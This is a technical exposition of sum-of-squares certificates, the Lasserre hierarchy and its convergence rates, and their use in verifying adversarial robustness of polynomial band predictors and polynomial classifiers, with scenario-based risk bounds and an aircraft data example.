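The parabola needed only quadratics, for which, as for polynomials in one variable, being non-negative and being SOS are the same thing. Hilbert showed that the only other such case is degree four in two variables. Laurent and Slot give the first explicit example of a polynomial that is non-negative but not SOS, which Theodore Motzkin found in 1967. With x and y as single variables, it is

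M(x, y) = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

The Motzkin polynomial, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y², is non-negative because the average of three non-negative numbers is at least the cube root of their product. For x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1, that root is x²y², so their sum is at least 3x²y².

To see that M is not SOS, suppose M = Σ qⱼ². Each qⱼ has degree at most three. Setting y = 0 gives M = 1, so the squares of the qⱼ(x, 0) sum to 1. Leading terms of squares cannot cancel, so each qⱼ(x, 0) is a constant, and qⱼ has no terms in x, x² or x³ alone. Setting x = 0 rules out y, y² and y³ in the same way. The only monomials left are 1, xy, x²y and xy². Among their products, only (xy)² gives x²y², so the coefficient of x²y² in Σ qⱼ² is a sum of squares of real numbers and cannot be negative. In M it is −3, so no such qⱼ exist.

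The same argument holds if we add any constant to M, so an SOS search over the whole plane cannot prove any lower bound on M, even though M has a minimum of 0, at the four points (±1, ±1).

Restricting the claim to a region can help. On the square where |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1,

M = y²(1 − x²)² + x²(1 − y²)² + (1 − x²)(1 − y²),

and every term is non-negative there. But the last term is a product of two constraints, which the procedure above does not use. A proof for the whole plane is also possible after multiplying M by a positive polynomial:

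(1 + x² + y²)M = (x²y − y)² + (xy² − x)² + (x²y² − 1)² + ¼(xy³ − x³y)² + ¾(xy³ + x³y − 2xy)².

Dividing by 1 + x² + y² then shows that M ≥ 0.

### When a certificate exists

A theorem that guarantees a certificate of this kind is a *Positivstellensatz*, German for "positivity theorem". The procedure above rests on one that Mihai Putinar proved in 1993. Suppose that m is strictly positive on A, and that the inequalities gᵢ ≥ 0 satisfy the *Archimedean condition*: for some number R,

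R − ‖x‖² = σ₀ + Σ σᵢgᵢ, with every σ a sum of squares.

Then m itself has the form σ₀ + Σ σᵢgᵢ. The theorem does not limit the degree.

The Archimedean condition is an algebraic proof that the region is bounded. A ball centred at the origin satisfies it immediately. For the box [−1, 1]ⁿ, adding up the constraints 1 − xᵢ² gives n − ‖x‖². The condition depends on how the inequalities describe the region, and a bounded region can fail it. For example, the inequalities x ≥ 1/2, y ≥ 1/2 and xy ≤ 1 describe a region on which x² + y² is at most 4.25, so 9 − x² − y² is positive there. Yet it has no certificate

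σ₀ + σ₁(x − 1/2) + σ₂(y − 1/2) + σ₃(1 − xy).

If the highest degree in this sum is even, its leading part is non-negative wherever xy < 0. If the highest degree is odd, the leading part is non-negative wherever x and y are both positive. The leading part of 9 − x² − y² is negative everywhere except at the origin, so the sum cannot equal 9 − x² − y². Laurent and Slot point out that adding the inequality of a ball that contains the region, such as 5 − x² − y² ≥ 0 here, solves the problem. Adversarial regions come with known bounds, so the condition is rarely an obstacle in verification.

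Strict positivity is harder to guarantee. The polynomial (1 − x²)(1 − y²) is non-negative on the square and zero on its sides, but has no Putinar certificate of any degree (recounted in Taveira Blomenhofer, Gribling and colleagues, 2026, *Optimal degree bounds for sum-of-squares representations*). A predictor whose boundary just touches the region can have the same problem. The lower edge of the parabolic band did not have this problem because its margin and region are both quadratic.

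Konrad Schmüdgen's theorem, from 1991, allows products of constraints as well:

m = σ₀ + Σ σᵢgᵢ + Σ σᵢⱼgᵢgⱼ + …

Schmüdgen's theorem requires only that A be compact and m strictly positive on it, so it doesn't matter which constraints describe A. Because the certificate can include products of constraints, (1 − x²)(1 − y²) is trivial to certify, and the formula for M on the square is a certificate of this kind. However, s constraints have 2ˢ products, counting the empty one, so Schmüdgen's form has up to 2ˢ SOS polynomials, while Putinar's has s + 1. Limiting the degree to 2k removes most of these, but at order two an ℓ∞ ball around a 784-pixel image still has 306,936 pairs of constraints to include.

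The theorem of Krivine and Stengle drops both compactness and strict positivity. In the form that Laurent and Slot give, m is non-negative on A if and only if

p₁m = m²ᑫ + p₂

for some integer q ≥ 0 and some p₁ and p₂ of Schmüdgen's form. The polynomial p₁ acts as a denominator, like 1 + x² + y² for M. This covers every true claim, but the search is more awkward, because putting m − t in place of m multiplies the unknown t by the unknown p₁. The equations are then no longer linear, so one has to fix t and q, test whether an identity exists, and try again with other values.

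*A Semi-Algebraic Framework for Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions* (Clark, 2022) uses another form of the theorem to prove that a system of polynomial conditions has no solution. Clark's conditions describe states on the boundary of a control system's safe set from which no permitted control input can keep the system safe. For containment, the conditions would be gᵢ ≥ 0, −m ≥ 0 and m ≠ 0, and any point that satisfies all of them is a counterexample.

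### Raising the order: the Lasserre hierarchy

Let tₖ be the best bound at order k. A certificate of order k is also a certificate of order k + 1, so the bounds can only improve:

tₖ ≤ tₖ₊₁ ≤ … ≤ m*,

where m* is the worst-case margin. This sequence of SDPs is the *Lasserre hierarchy*. Under the Archimedean condition, the bounds converge to m*. For any ε > 0, the polynomial m − m* + ε is strictly positive on A, so Putinar's theorem gives it a certificate of some order, and from that order on tₖ ≥ m* − ε. The matrices grow quickly with the order, so in practice only the first few orders are affordable.

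If m* > 0, some finite order certifies containment. If m* < 0, every tₖ is negative, so raising the order never decides the check and an attack has to find the counterexample. If m* = 0, the bounds may reach zero, as they did for the parabola at order one, or approach it without ever reaching it. The method is therefore sound at every order (in exact arithmetic) but not complete by itself.

### The moment view

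Every SDP has a dual, a second SDP that bounds the first one's optimal value, from below if the first is a minimization and from above if it is a maximization. The dual of the certificate search is the moment lifting from the first section, extended to higher degrees.

The minimum m* equals the smallest average of m over all probability distributions on A, because no average can be below the minimum and a distribution concentrated at a worst point attains it. Since m is a polynomial, its average is a linear function of the distribution's *moments*, the averages of the monomials. The relaxation treats the moments up to degree 2k as unknowns and requires them to meet only some of the conditions that the moments of a true distribution on A satisfy.

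The University of Washington notes call such a set of numbers a *pseudo-expectation*. It assigns a value Ẽ[p] to every polynomial p of degree at most 2k, and it is linear in p, with Ẽ[1] = 1. It also satisfies

Ẽ[q²] ≥ 0 and Ẽ[q²gᵢ] ≥ 0

for every polynomial q for which the degrees stay within 2k. To check these conditions, arrange the unknowns in a *moment matrix*, whose entry for two monomials is the value of their product. Then Ẽ[q²] = cᵀMc, where M is now this matrix and c is the coefficient vector of q, so the first condition holds for every q exactly when the matrix is positive semidefinite. The condition on each gᵢ gives a similar matrix, called a *localising matrix*.

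Applying Ẽ to both sides of a certificate gives

Ẽ[m] − t = Ẽ[σ₀] + Σ Ẽ[σᵢgᵢ] ≥ 0.

So no certificate of order k can prove a bound above Ẽ[m]. If the constraints include a ball, the notes show that the best provable t equals the smallest possible Ẽ[m]. A pseudo-expectation with Ẽ[m] < 0 proves that order k cannot certify containment. It is not a counterexample, because it may not correspond to any distribution on A.

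For the lower edge of the parabola, the order-one dual has a solution with

Ẽ[u] = 0, Ẽ[y] = −1/2, Ẽ[u²] = 1/2, Ẽ[uy] = 0 and Ẽ[y²] = 1/4.

These are the moments of a true distribution that puts half its weight on each of the two nearest boundary points, (0.707, −0.5) and (−0.707, −0.5). The average margin is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, as the certificate requires. For the triangle in the maximum-cut example, by contrast, at order one each of the three products can equal −1/2, which gives a sum of −3/2, although the true sum is never below −1 on the box.

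Distributions also give upper bounds on m*. Laurent and Slot describe a second hierarchy, which multiplies a fixed reference distribution on A by an SOS density chosen to minimise the average of m. The result is always a true distribution, so a negative average proves that m is negative somewhere in A.

### How fast the bounds converge

The error of the hierarchy at order k is m* − tₖ, and in one family of examples it has an exact formula. The interval from −1 to 1 is the set where (1 − x)³(1 + x) ≥ 0. With this description and the margin 1 − x, whose minimum on the interval is zero, the error is 1/(2k(k − 1)). Henrion and Safey El Din (2026), in *Convergence rate of the moment-SOS hierarchy for univariate polynomial optimization*, use the example to show that their general result for one variable, an error of order 1/k² at worst, cannot be improved. At order two, the error is 1/4, and the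 certificate is

(1 − x) + 1/4 = ((1 − x)² − (1 − x) − 1/2)² + (1 − x)³(1 + x).

At order ten, the error is still 1/180. But if the inequality 1 − x² ≥ 0 describes the same interval, then

1 − x = ½(1 − x)² + ½(1 − x²),

and order one is exact. The cubed factor flattens the constraint at x = 1, so points just outside the interval hardly violate it.

In several variables, the *Łojasiewicz exponent* Ł measures this flatness. It is 1 if the violation of the constraints grows at least in proportion to the distance from the region, and 3 for the cubed constraint above. *Degree Bounds for Positivstellensätze of general semialgebraic sets* (Heijmans-Kuryatnikova, Vera and Zuluaga, 2026) bounds the degree of a Putinar certificate by a multiple of κ^(2Ł), where κ is a condition number that grows as the polynomial's minimum on the region approaches zero. The best earlier exponent was 7Ł + 3, so for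 Ł = 1 the exponent fell from 10 to 2.

For the box [−1, 1]ⁿ, Lorenzo Baldi and Lucas Slot showed in 2024 that the error falls at least as fast as 1/r, where r is the highest degree in the certificate, or twice the order. In *Revisiting the convergence rate of the Lasserre hierarchy for polynomial optimization* (2025), Gribling, de Klerk and Vera improved this by bounding the error by a fixed fraction ε of the polynomial's range on the box plus a remainder that shrinks like log r/r². They note that the hierarchy reaches any fixed accuracy after finitely many steps anyway, so the result is not a convergence rate in the usual sense. They also showed that their technique cannot give a rate faster than 1/r².

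In October 2026, Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues announced rates that are the best possible in the worst case:

| Description of the region | Products of constraints? | Best earlier upper bound on the error | New optimal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, one quadratic per coordinate | No | (log k)³/k² | 1/k⁴ |
| Box, one quadratic per coordinate | Yes | 1/k² | 1/k⁴ |
| Archimedean, independent gradients | No | 1/k^(1/2) | 1/k⁴ |
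| Any Archimedean description | No | 1/k^(1/(2Ł)) | (log k)⁴/k² |
| Any description of a compact region | Yes | 1/k^(1/Ł) | (log k)²/k² |

"Independent gradients" means that, at each point of the region, the gradients of the constraints that equal zero there are linearly independent. Balls, ellipsoids and boxes in their standard descriptions satisfy this condition. A ball restricted to valid pixel values can violate it when the sphere just touches one of the limits, because the two constraints' gradients are parallel at that point.

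Including products of constraints improves the general convergence rate only by a logarithmic factor, and on a box with four or more variables it does not improve the worst-case rate. But in two variables, products give every polynomial that is non-negative on the square an exact certificate, whereas without them the error for (1 − x²)(1 − y²) falls no faster than 1/k⁴.

The slow general rate comes from describing a region with awkward inequalities. The example that attains it is the eighth of a ball where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all non-negative, described using x₁x₂x₃ + x₃⁵ ≥ 0 instead of x₃ ≥ 0. Someone who writes down an adversarial region can usually avoid such inequalities.

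The announcement has no written proofs yet. Its authors produced the results with extensive use of generative AI, and they have published formal proofs that Lean, a program for checking mathematics, can verify. This is strong evidence, provided that the formal statements match the claims in the text. The general Archimedean rate also has a conventional written proof. Zhao and Gan (2026), in *Sharp Degree Bounds for Putinar Certificates in Terms of the Positivity Margin*, scale the polynomial so that its absolute value is at most 1 on a large surrounding box, and let δ be its minimum on the region. The degree needed is then at most a constant times

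log²(2/δ)/√δ.

The constant depends on the constraints and on the polynomial's degree, but not on its other coefficients. If the regions around different data points have the same size and shape, shifting each one to the origin gives them all the same constraints, so one constant covers every check, though the theorem doesn't give its value.

These rates do not guarantee a useful bound at low order, mainly because the constants are missing. A rate of 1/k⁴ means that doubling the order k eventually divides the guaranteed error by 16. It does not limit the error at order one or two, because the bounds hold only beyond some starting order, which also depends on the problem.

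Where explicit constants exist, they are very large. For a polynomial of degree four in three variables on a box, with an allowed error of about a tenth of its range, Gribling and colleagues' conditions require r/log r to be at least 96,000, so r is about 1.36 million. The certificate's degree is 1,002 times r, or about 1.4 billion. The older bound of Baldi and Slot guarantees the same accuracy at degree 313,000, even if its unspecified constant takes the largest permitted value. The newer bound therefore gives the weaker guarantee here, despite its faster rate. Even degree 313,000 would need a Gram matrix with about 600 trillion rows.

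These figures are guarantees for the hardest polynomials, and a particular margin may need a much lower order. The parabolic band needed only order one. That result came from the S-lemma, which applies because the margin and the region are both quadratic, and could not have been predicted from any convergence rate. For margins of higher degree, one usually finds out whether a low order is enough by solving the SDP and checking t.

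## Checking a polynomial band predictor around every data point

A band predictor has two edges, so checking it takes two certificates for each data point. The results give the number of data points whose adversarial regions extend outside the band. Campi and colleagues proved that this number, with a small correction for overfitting, bounds the probability that a new point's adversarial region will extend outside the band.

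### Training the band

The band comes from *support vector regression*, which weighs the width of the band against the errors at points outside it. The centre line is f(u) = wᵀφ(u) + b, where φ(u) is the feature vector. With N data points, training solves

minimise γ + τ‖w‖² + ρ(ξ₁ + … + ξ_N)

subject to |yᵢ − f(uᵢ)| ≤ γ + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for each data point i.

The slack ξᵢ is zero for a point inside the band and otherwise equals the vertical distance to the nearer edge. The user chooses τ, which discourages large weights, and ρ, which penalizes leaving points outside the band. The band encloses all the training data when ρ is large, but becomes narrower and misses some points when ρ is small. The features can have any degree, but the unknowns w, b, γ and ξᵢ enter the constraints linearly, so training is a convex problem even when the containment check is not.

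A robust band should satisfy the constraint at every point of each adversarial region, but that would require infinitely many constraints. Campi and colleagues replace each data point with a finite set of perturbed copies. Each copy gets its own constraint, and all copies of a data point share one slack. This multiplies the number of constraints by the number of copies and keeps the problem convex.

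The comparison covers five bands on the synthetic data described earlier. The "five copies" below are the centre and the four outer points of each disc. The *adversarial risk* is the probability that the region around a new point extends outside the band.

| ρ | Copies used in training | Half-width γ | Discs not contained | Bounds on the adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Data point only | 0.377 | 24 | 1.6% to 11% |
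| 0.05 | Data point only | 0.200 | 67 | 7.2% to 22% |
| 4 | Five, on the disc | 0.426 | 7 | 0 to 5.5% |
| 0.05 | Five, on the disc | 0.247 | 32 | 2.5% to 13% |
| 4 | Five, on a disc 50% larger | 0.460 | 0 | at most 4.4% |

With five copies on the disc, lowering ρ from 4 to 0.05 makes the band 42% narrower and raises the upper risk bound from 5.5% to 13%. The paper reports a 58% reduction in width, but the new width, 0.247, is 58% of the old width, 0.426. The robust band with ρ = 0.05 is about a third narrower than the plain band with ρ = 4, and its upper risk bound is only slightly higher, at 13% against 11%. On these data, leaving a few awkward regions uncovered gave a better trade-off between width and risk than widening the band everywhere to reach every data point.

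### Two certificates per data point

Training fixes f and γ, so the two margins m₁ and m₂ from the first section are known polynomials. In the aircraft problem, the region around each data point is the ellipsoid described there. One of its semi-axes, 0.5 + 0.5|ψ|, contains an absolute value, but this causes no difficulty, because ψ is the sideslip angle at the data point and so is a fixed number. Measure each coordinate from the data point in units of its semi-axis, and call the new coordinates s = (s₁, s₂, s₃). The ellipsoid becomes the unit ball

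g(s) = 1 − s₁² − s₂² − s₃² ≥ 0,

which is the same for every data point. The margins are still polynomials of degree four, and a certificate for one of them has the form

m(s) − t = σ₀(s) + σ₁(s)g(s).

A quartic margin needs a relaxation order of at least two. At order two, σ₀ has degree four, and the rows of its Gram matrix correspond to the ten monomials of degree at most two in three variables (the constant, the three variables and their six products). The matrix is therefore 10×10. The multiplier σ₁ has degree two, so its Gram matrix is 4×4. The two symmetric matrices have 55 and 10 free entries, which makes 66 unknowns with t. Matching the coefficients of a quartic in three variables gives 35 equations.

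This semidefinite program is very small. With 1,350 data points and two edges, there are 2,700 independent programs, which can be solved in parallel. Many can be skipped, because a data point outside the band already shows that containment fails, and a bound that takes less compute may be enough for points well inside it.

Quartics in three variables are not among Hilbert's cases, so order two may leave some true claims undecided. The order-three problem is still small, with matrices of size 20×20 and 10×10 and 84 equations. It makes sense to use it only on the regions that order two leaves undecided.

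A variant of the certificate bounds the critical radius instead of checking one fixed region. Suppose that an attack has found an error at distance R from the data point, in the scaled coordinates. The variant looks for the largest t that satisfies

‖s‖² − t = σ₀(s) − σ₁(s)m(s) + σ₂(s)(R² − ‖s‖²).

At any point within distance R where the margin is zero or negative, every term on the right is non-negative, so the point is at least √t from the centre. The band therefore contains the ball of radius √t. For the lower edge of the parabolic band, rearranging the certificate from the previous section gives such an identity:

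u² + y² − 3/4 = (y + 1/2)² − (1 + y − u²).

No error below the band is closer to the origin than √3/2.

The parabola needed no term in R, but a quartic band usually needs one. At order two, σ₁ is a non-negative number. Without the R term, the fourth-degree part of σ₀ would be σ₁ times the fourth-degree part of f for the upper edge, and −σ₁ times it for the lower edge. The leading part of a sum of squares cannot take negative values, so σ₁ would have to be zero for at least one edge, and the best t would then be zero.

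One certified radius per edge is enough to draw the whole plot of risk against disturbance strength, with no further optimisation.

### Interval predictor models and the Bernstein basis

The band of constant width is a simple *interval predictor model*, a regression model that returns an interval of outputs. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) traces the idea to interval regression analysis. Ishibuchi and Tanaka (1990) used linear programming to choose interval-valued parameters so that the predicted intervals contain every observed output and are as narrow as possible. Neural networks are harder to train this way because each observation adds a non-convex constraint. A common alternative is to train the network to minimise its largest error, then extend the interval by that error on either side of the prediction.

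Crespo, Giesy and Kenny, in *Interval Predictor Models with a Formal Characterization of Uncertainty and Reliability*, let the parameters vary over a hyper-rectangle. Suppose the output is Σ pⱼφⱼ(u) and each parameter pⱼ can take any value from lⱼ to hⱼ. The possible outputs at u form an interval with

centre Σ ½(hⱼ + lⱼ)φⱼ(u) and half-width Σ ½(hⱼ − lⱼ)|φⱼ(u)|.

If only the constant term has a range, the half-width is the same everywhere, as in support vector regression. Otherwise the band can widen where the data are more scattered, but the absolute values then make its edges non-polynomial, which is a problem for a sum-of-squares check.

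*Bernstein polynomials* remove the absolute values. On the interval from 0 to 1, the Bernstein polynomials of degree d are

Bᵢ(x) = C(d, i) xⁱ(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ⁱ, for i = 0, 1, …, d,

where C(d, i) is the binomial coefficient. They are non-negative on the interval, so |Bᵢ| = Bᵢ there. A model with these features has the upper edge Σ hᵢBᵢ(u) and the lower edge Σ lᵢBᵢ(u), and both are polynomials as long as u stays in the interval. This may be why Campi and colleagues single out Bernstein features as a case for sum-of-squares optimisation. For a band of constant width, any polynomial features would do.

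The Bernstein polynomials of a given degree also sum to 1, by the binomial expansion of (x + 1 − x)ᵈ. If p(x) = Σ bᵢBᵢ(x), then p(x) is a weighted average of the coefficients bᵢ, so

min bᵢ ≤ p(x) ≤ max bᵢ for every x from 0 to 1.

Finding the coefficients takes no optimisation. If p(x) = Σ aⱼxʲ, then bᵢ is the sum of aⱼC(i, j)/C(d, j) over j from 0 to i.

Take the margin p(x) = 1 − 3x + 3x². Its Bernstein coefficients of degree two are 1, −1/2 and 1, so the lower bound is −1/2 and the check is undecided, although the true minimum is 1/4. There are two ways to tighten the bound. One is to write p in Bernstein polynomials of a higher degree. At degree three, the coefficients are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which means that

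1 − 3x + 3x² = (1 − x)³ + x³,

and this is visibly non-negative on the interval. The other is to cut the interval in half. The coefficients are then 1, 1/4 and 1/4 on the left half and 1/4, 1/4 and 1 on the right half, so the bound is exact. A sum-of-squares search finds the exact answer without either step, since p(x) − 1/4 = 3(x − 1/2)².

A Bernstein expansion with non-negative coefficients is itself a Schmüdgen-type certificate with constant multipliers, because each Bernstein polynomial is a product of the constraints x ≥ 0 and 1 − x ≥ 0, with repeats. *Polytope Based Computation Of Polynomial Ranges* (2012) uses polytopes related to Bernstein polynomials to bound a polynomial in several variables by linear programming, which takes less computation than semidefinite programming. NASA used Bernstein bounds for related problems. In *A Unifying Framework to Uncertainty Quantification of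 Polynomial Systems*, Crespo, Giesy and Kenny used them to bound the failure probabilities of systems whose design requirements depend polynomially on uncertain quantities.

In several variables, the basis consists of products of Bernstein polynomials, one for each variable. An aircraft margin has degree at most four in each input and one in the output, so it has 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 coefficients. These bound the margin on a box, and the smallest box around an ellipsoid has nearly twice the ellipsoid's volume. The box's corners are outside the adversarial region but can still lower the bound. Bernstein coefficients are therefore a good first test for data points deep inside the band. The semidefinite program can check the rest, since it works with the ellipsoid directly.

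### Building containment into the training

Lacerda and Crespo (2017), in *Interval Predictor Models for Data with Measurement Uncertainty*, used semidefinite programming and sums of squares to construct the predictor, so containment is enforced during training rather than checked afterward. For precise measurements, their models contain every observation with the smallest possible spread. For data with biases and random measurement error, the models contain the entire region in which each observation is expected to fall.

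The reason this can work is that the margin γ − y + wᵀφ(u) + b is linear in w, b and γ. When one matches coefficients in

m(x) = σ₀(x) + σ₁(x)g(x),

the equations remain linear if the predictor's parameters are unknown along with the Gram matrices. A single semidefinite program can therefore search for a band and all its certificates together. Any exact solution is a band with proofs of containment attached. The band may be slightly wider than necessary, since a region can lie inside a narrower band that has no certificate at the chosen order.

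The drawback is that the combined problem is large. For 1,350 points and a quartic band, the 2,700 small problems merge into one with 175,500 matrix entries and 94,500 equations, all linked by the band's 16 parameters. Lacerda and Crespo propose an algorithm to reduce the computation needed to enclose all the regions. Later work kept the same tools. Gomes and Lacerda designed interval predictors for systems with two inputs and one output in *Modelo preditor de intervalos para sistemas com duas entradas e saída singular*, and Lacerda, Martins and Nepomuceno (2018) used interval predictors to select the structure of polynomial models for chaotic data.

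Training on a few copies and checking afterwards keeps both steps small, at the price of some regions that extend outside the band.

### From a count to a bound on the risk

The fraction of training points whose regions extend outside the band is an obvious estimate of the adversarial risk, but it tends to be too low, because the training chose the band to suit those very points. Campi and colleagues correct for this with the *adversarial complexity* s, which is the number of training points that meet at least one of these conditions:

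- the band does not contain the point's adversarial region;
- one of the point's training copies lies exactly on an edge of the band;
- one of the point's training copies lies outside the band.

The second condition corrects for overfitting, because the points that touch an edge of the band are the ones that determine it. The third condition is redundant when all the copies come from the adversarial region.

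A leave-one-out argument, using the same properties as their proof, shows why this is the right count. Let the result of training be the band together with a list of the training points whose regions it does not contain. Draw N + 1 points, hold one out and train on the other N. Adding the held-out point to the training set changes the result exactly when the region around that point extends outside the band, because then either the band changes or the list gets longer. With probability 1, the adversarial complexity s is the number of points in the full set whose removal changes the result. Since the data are independent draws from one distribution, each of the N + 1 points is equally likely to be the one held out, so the average risk after training on N points equals the average of s/(N + 1) over training sets of N + 1 points.

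That is a statement about averages. The theorem concerns the particular training set at hand:

with probability at least 1 − β, ε₋(s) ≤ adversarial risk ≤ ε₊(s).

The user chooses β, which bounds the probability of drawing a training set so unrepresentative that the interval is wrong. The functions ε₋ and ε₊ depend only on N, β and the count. To compute them for a count k < N, solve

C(N, k) tᴺ⁻ᵏ = (β/2N) Σ C(i, k) tⁱ⁻ᵏ + (β/6N) Σ C(i, k) tⁱ⁻ᵏ,

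where i runs from k to N − 1 in the first sum and from N + 1 to 4N in the second. The equation has two non-negative solutions. Subtracting the smaller from 1 gives ε₊(k), and subtracting the larger gives ε₋(k), or zero if the result is negative. Both functions increase with k, and both approach k/N as N grows. There is also an explicit formula,

ε₊(k) ≤ k/N + 2√(k + 1)·(√ln(k + 1) + 4 + √ln(1/β))/N + ln(1/β)/N,

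but it is loose. For N = 1,350, k = 14 and β = 0.0001 it gives 6.7%, when the exact value is 2.93%. Its main use is to show that confidence is cheap, since β appears only inside a logarithm.

The theorem is *distribution-free*, meaning that it holds for any data distribution in which the output has a probability density for each input. This condition rules out accidental ties at the edge. The theorem also requires the data to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), but the true relationship need not be a polynomial, and no separate test set is needed. If some copies lie outside the adversarial region, as in the last row of the table above, only the upper bound holds. A point may then be counted because of a copy that the adversary cannot reach, so the count can overstate the risk.

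The theorem also requires that the rule for generating copies depend only on the data point, not on the rest of the training set. It is easy to break this condition by adding a verifier's counterexamples to the copies and retraining. The counterexamples depend on the trained band, and therefore on all the training data, so the theorem as stated no longer applies. The retrained band may well be better, but estimating its risk would require fresh data.

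### The aircraft bands

The first section described two aircraft bands, a plain one trained on the data points alone and a robust one trained on 15 copies of each point. Campi and colleagues drew the training points at random from the 36,006 measurements in 12 flights, and chose ρ large enough for each band to enclose all its training data. They set β to 0.0001. They tested the bands on two sets of 5,000 points, one from the remaining measurements of the same flights and one from the four flights they had held back.

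| | Plain band | Robust band |
|---|---|---|
| Half-width γ | 0.127 | 0.150 |
| Adversarial complexity | 108 | 14 |
| Bounds on the adversarial risk | 4.8% to 12.0% | 0.20% to 2.93% |
| Test points outside the band, same 12 flights | 1.36% | 0.20% |
| Test points outside the band, 4 other flights | 1.92% | 0.34% |

The robust band's upper risk bound is about a quarter of the plain band's because far fewer ellipsoids extend outside it. If the adversarial region shrinks to the data point itself, the plain band's complexity is 16, the number of points that touch an edge. (The band also has 16 parameters, its 15 coefficients and γ.) With the ellipsoids, the count includes another 92 points that are strictly inside the band but too close to an edge for their ellipsoids to fit. The robust band's count is 14 with or without the ellipsoids, so any ellipsoid that extends outside that band belongs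 to a point with a copy on the edge, and the 15 copies represented the whole surface well.

The counts depend on the global minima of the two nearest-boundary programs. Campi and colleagues do not name the solver they used to find these minima. The order-two certificates above could confirm the result independently.

The theorem bounds the plain band's ordinary risk between 0.27% and 3.17%, and the band was wrong at 1.36% of points in the first test set. Adversarial risk is harder to observe because a flight gives single measurements, not whole ellipsoids. The paper estimates it by multiplying the error rate on the four held-back flights by four, as if each adversarial region had supplied four draws, one from each flight. This gives about 7.6% for the plain band and 1.36% for the robust band, both within the bounds.

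This second comparison is weak evidence. The paper notes that the factor of four overstates the risk by counting errors in the same region separately, and understates it by testing only four points of each region. For the plain band, any factor between 2.5 and 6.25 would have given a figure within the bounds, and the range is wider for the robust band.

Successive measurements in a flight are strongly related, so the i.i.d. assumption relies on random selection to make the sample, in the paper's words, "approximately independent". But the points all come from 12 particular flights, so the theorem applies only to a new point from those flights. A guarantee for a thirteenth flight has to come from the ellipsoids, whose semi-axes describe how far points typically move between flights. If a new flight deviates further than that, the 2.93% figure does not apply to it. Treating each flight as a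 single draw would avoid this problem but leave N = 12, which is far too few for a useful bound.

### Undecided regions and missed violations

The theorem assumes an exact count, but a sum-of-squares check may leave some regions undecided, and a grid may miss some violations. These two problems have different consequences, which follow from the theorem and the fact that ε₋ and ε₊ increase with the count. Campi and colleagues do not draw this inference.

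Let s be the true complexity, and suppose that the user counts every undecided region as not contained. The reported count s⁺ is then at least s. Whenever the theorem's interval is correct,

adversarial risk ≤ ε₊(s) ≤ ε₊(s⁺),

so the upper bound stays valid with the same confidence. The lower bound does not, because ε₋(s⁺) may be greater than the true risk. Suppose, for instance, that a weak verifier had left 94 more regions of the robust aircraft band undecided. The count would be 108 instead of 14, and the reported interval would be 4.8% to 12.0%. The upper figure would be true but loose. The lower figure would contradict the correct interval, which ends at 2.93%.

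A grid that misses violations gives a count s⁻ ≤ s. The lower bound remains valid, but ε₊(s⁻) may be smaller than the true risk. In the extreme case, the grid contains only the data point. For the plain aircraft band, this grid finds no violations, so the count falls from 108 to the 16 touching points. The reported upper bound is then 3.17%, while the correct interval starts at 4.8%, so a user relying on the grid would claim a level of safety that the full check rules out at the stated confidence. A local solver that misses the nearest boundary point makes the same kind of error because it overstates the critical radius.

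A finer grid misses less, and Campi and colleagues report that gridding is often effective. But even a fine grid does not guarantee that s⁻ equals s, so the upper bound is unproven even when the count is right. A safety claim depends on the upper bound, which favours a sound verifier over an accurate but unproven one.

With both a verifier and an attack, one can keep a valid interval on both sides. Let s⁺ count every region without a certificate and every point with a copy on or very near an edge. Let s⁻ count only the regions with a genuine counterexample and the points whose copies certainly touch an edge. Then s⁻ ≤ s ≤ s⁺, and if the copies come from the adversarial region,

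ε₋(s⁻) ≤ adversarial risk ≤ ε₊(s⁺)

with confidence at least 1 − β. In the example with 94 undecided regions, this gives 0.20% to 12.0%. Each undecided region adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the upper bound, which helps to decide whether running the remaining ones at order three is worth the time.

### When new data come from a different distribution

Containment counts can also bound ordinary errors on data from a new source, such as a real device after training on a simulator. Let μ be the *Wasserstein distance* between the old and new distributions, which is the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one into the other. Take balls of radius R as the adversarial regions, and let s_R be the resulting complexity. Campi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − β,

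risk on the new distribution ≤ ε₊(s_R) + μ/R.

The proof pairs each new point with an old one so that the average distance within a pair is μ, or as close to μ as desired. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction μ/R of the pairs are more than R apart. In the remaining pairs, the new point is in the ball of radius R around the old one, so if the predictor misses the new point, it does not contain the whole ball.

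A larger R reduces μ/R but increases the count, and the best compromise depends on the data. The user may try h values of R and keep the best bound, but this multiplies β by h. If the verifier has already certified a radius for each data point, those radii give the counts for all values of R, because a ball of radius R lacks a certificate only if the certified radius is smaller than R. The theorem uses only the upper bound, so it still holds when those balls are counted as not contained.

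In the paper's example, the predictor is the convex hull of 500 random points in a unit disc, and an error is a new point outside the hull. For μ = 0.001, the best of 30 radii was 0.023 and gave a bound of 20.9%. Moving probability from just inside the hull to just outside it produced a distribution with an actual risk of 11.8%. With 2,000 points and μ = 0.0001, the bound was 6.6% and the corresponding risk 3.7%. The bound was less than twice the risk in both cases, but μ was known by construction. In an application, the user has to supply μ and cannot determine it from the old source's training data alone.

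## Checking classifiers whose scores are polynomials

The simplest classifier of this kind is a *polynomial threshold function* (PTF), which predicts +1 where a polynomial p(x) is non-negative and −1 elsewhere. For a data point with label c = ±1, the margin is c·p(x), so a check needs one certificate rather than the two needed for a band. A support vector machine with a polynomial kernel is also a PTF, because its score expands to a polynomial in the inputs. A *polynomial network* computes its scores by multiplying linear functions of the input together. It often has so many inputs that writing out the polynomial is infeasible, which limits the choice of verifier.

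### One check for each rival class

With K classes, containment depends on the minimum of the K − 1 score differences f_c − fᵢ between the true class c and its rivals. The minimum of several polynomials is generally not a polynomial, so each difference gets its own certificate. Multiplying the differences would give a single polynomial to certify. If this product is strictly positive on a ball and every difference is positive at the centre, no difference changes sign on the ball. But the product has a high degree, reaching 36 for ten classes with quartic scores.

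Certifying robustness requires all K − 1 proofs, but one counterexample refutes it. Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, therefore start with the rival class that scores highest at the data point and stop at the first failure.

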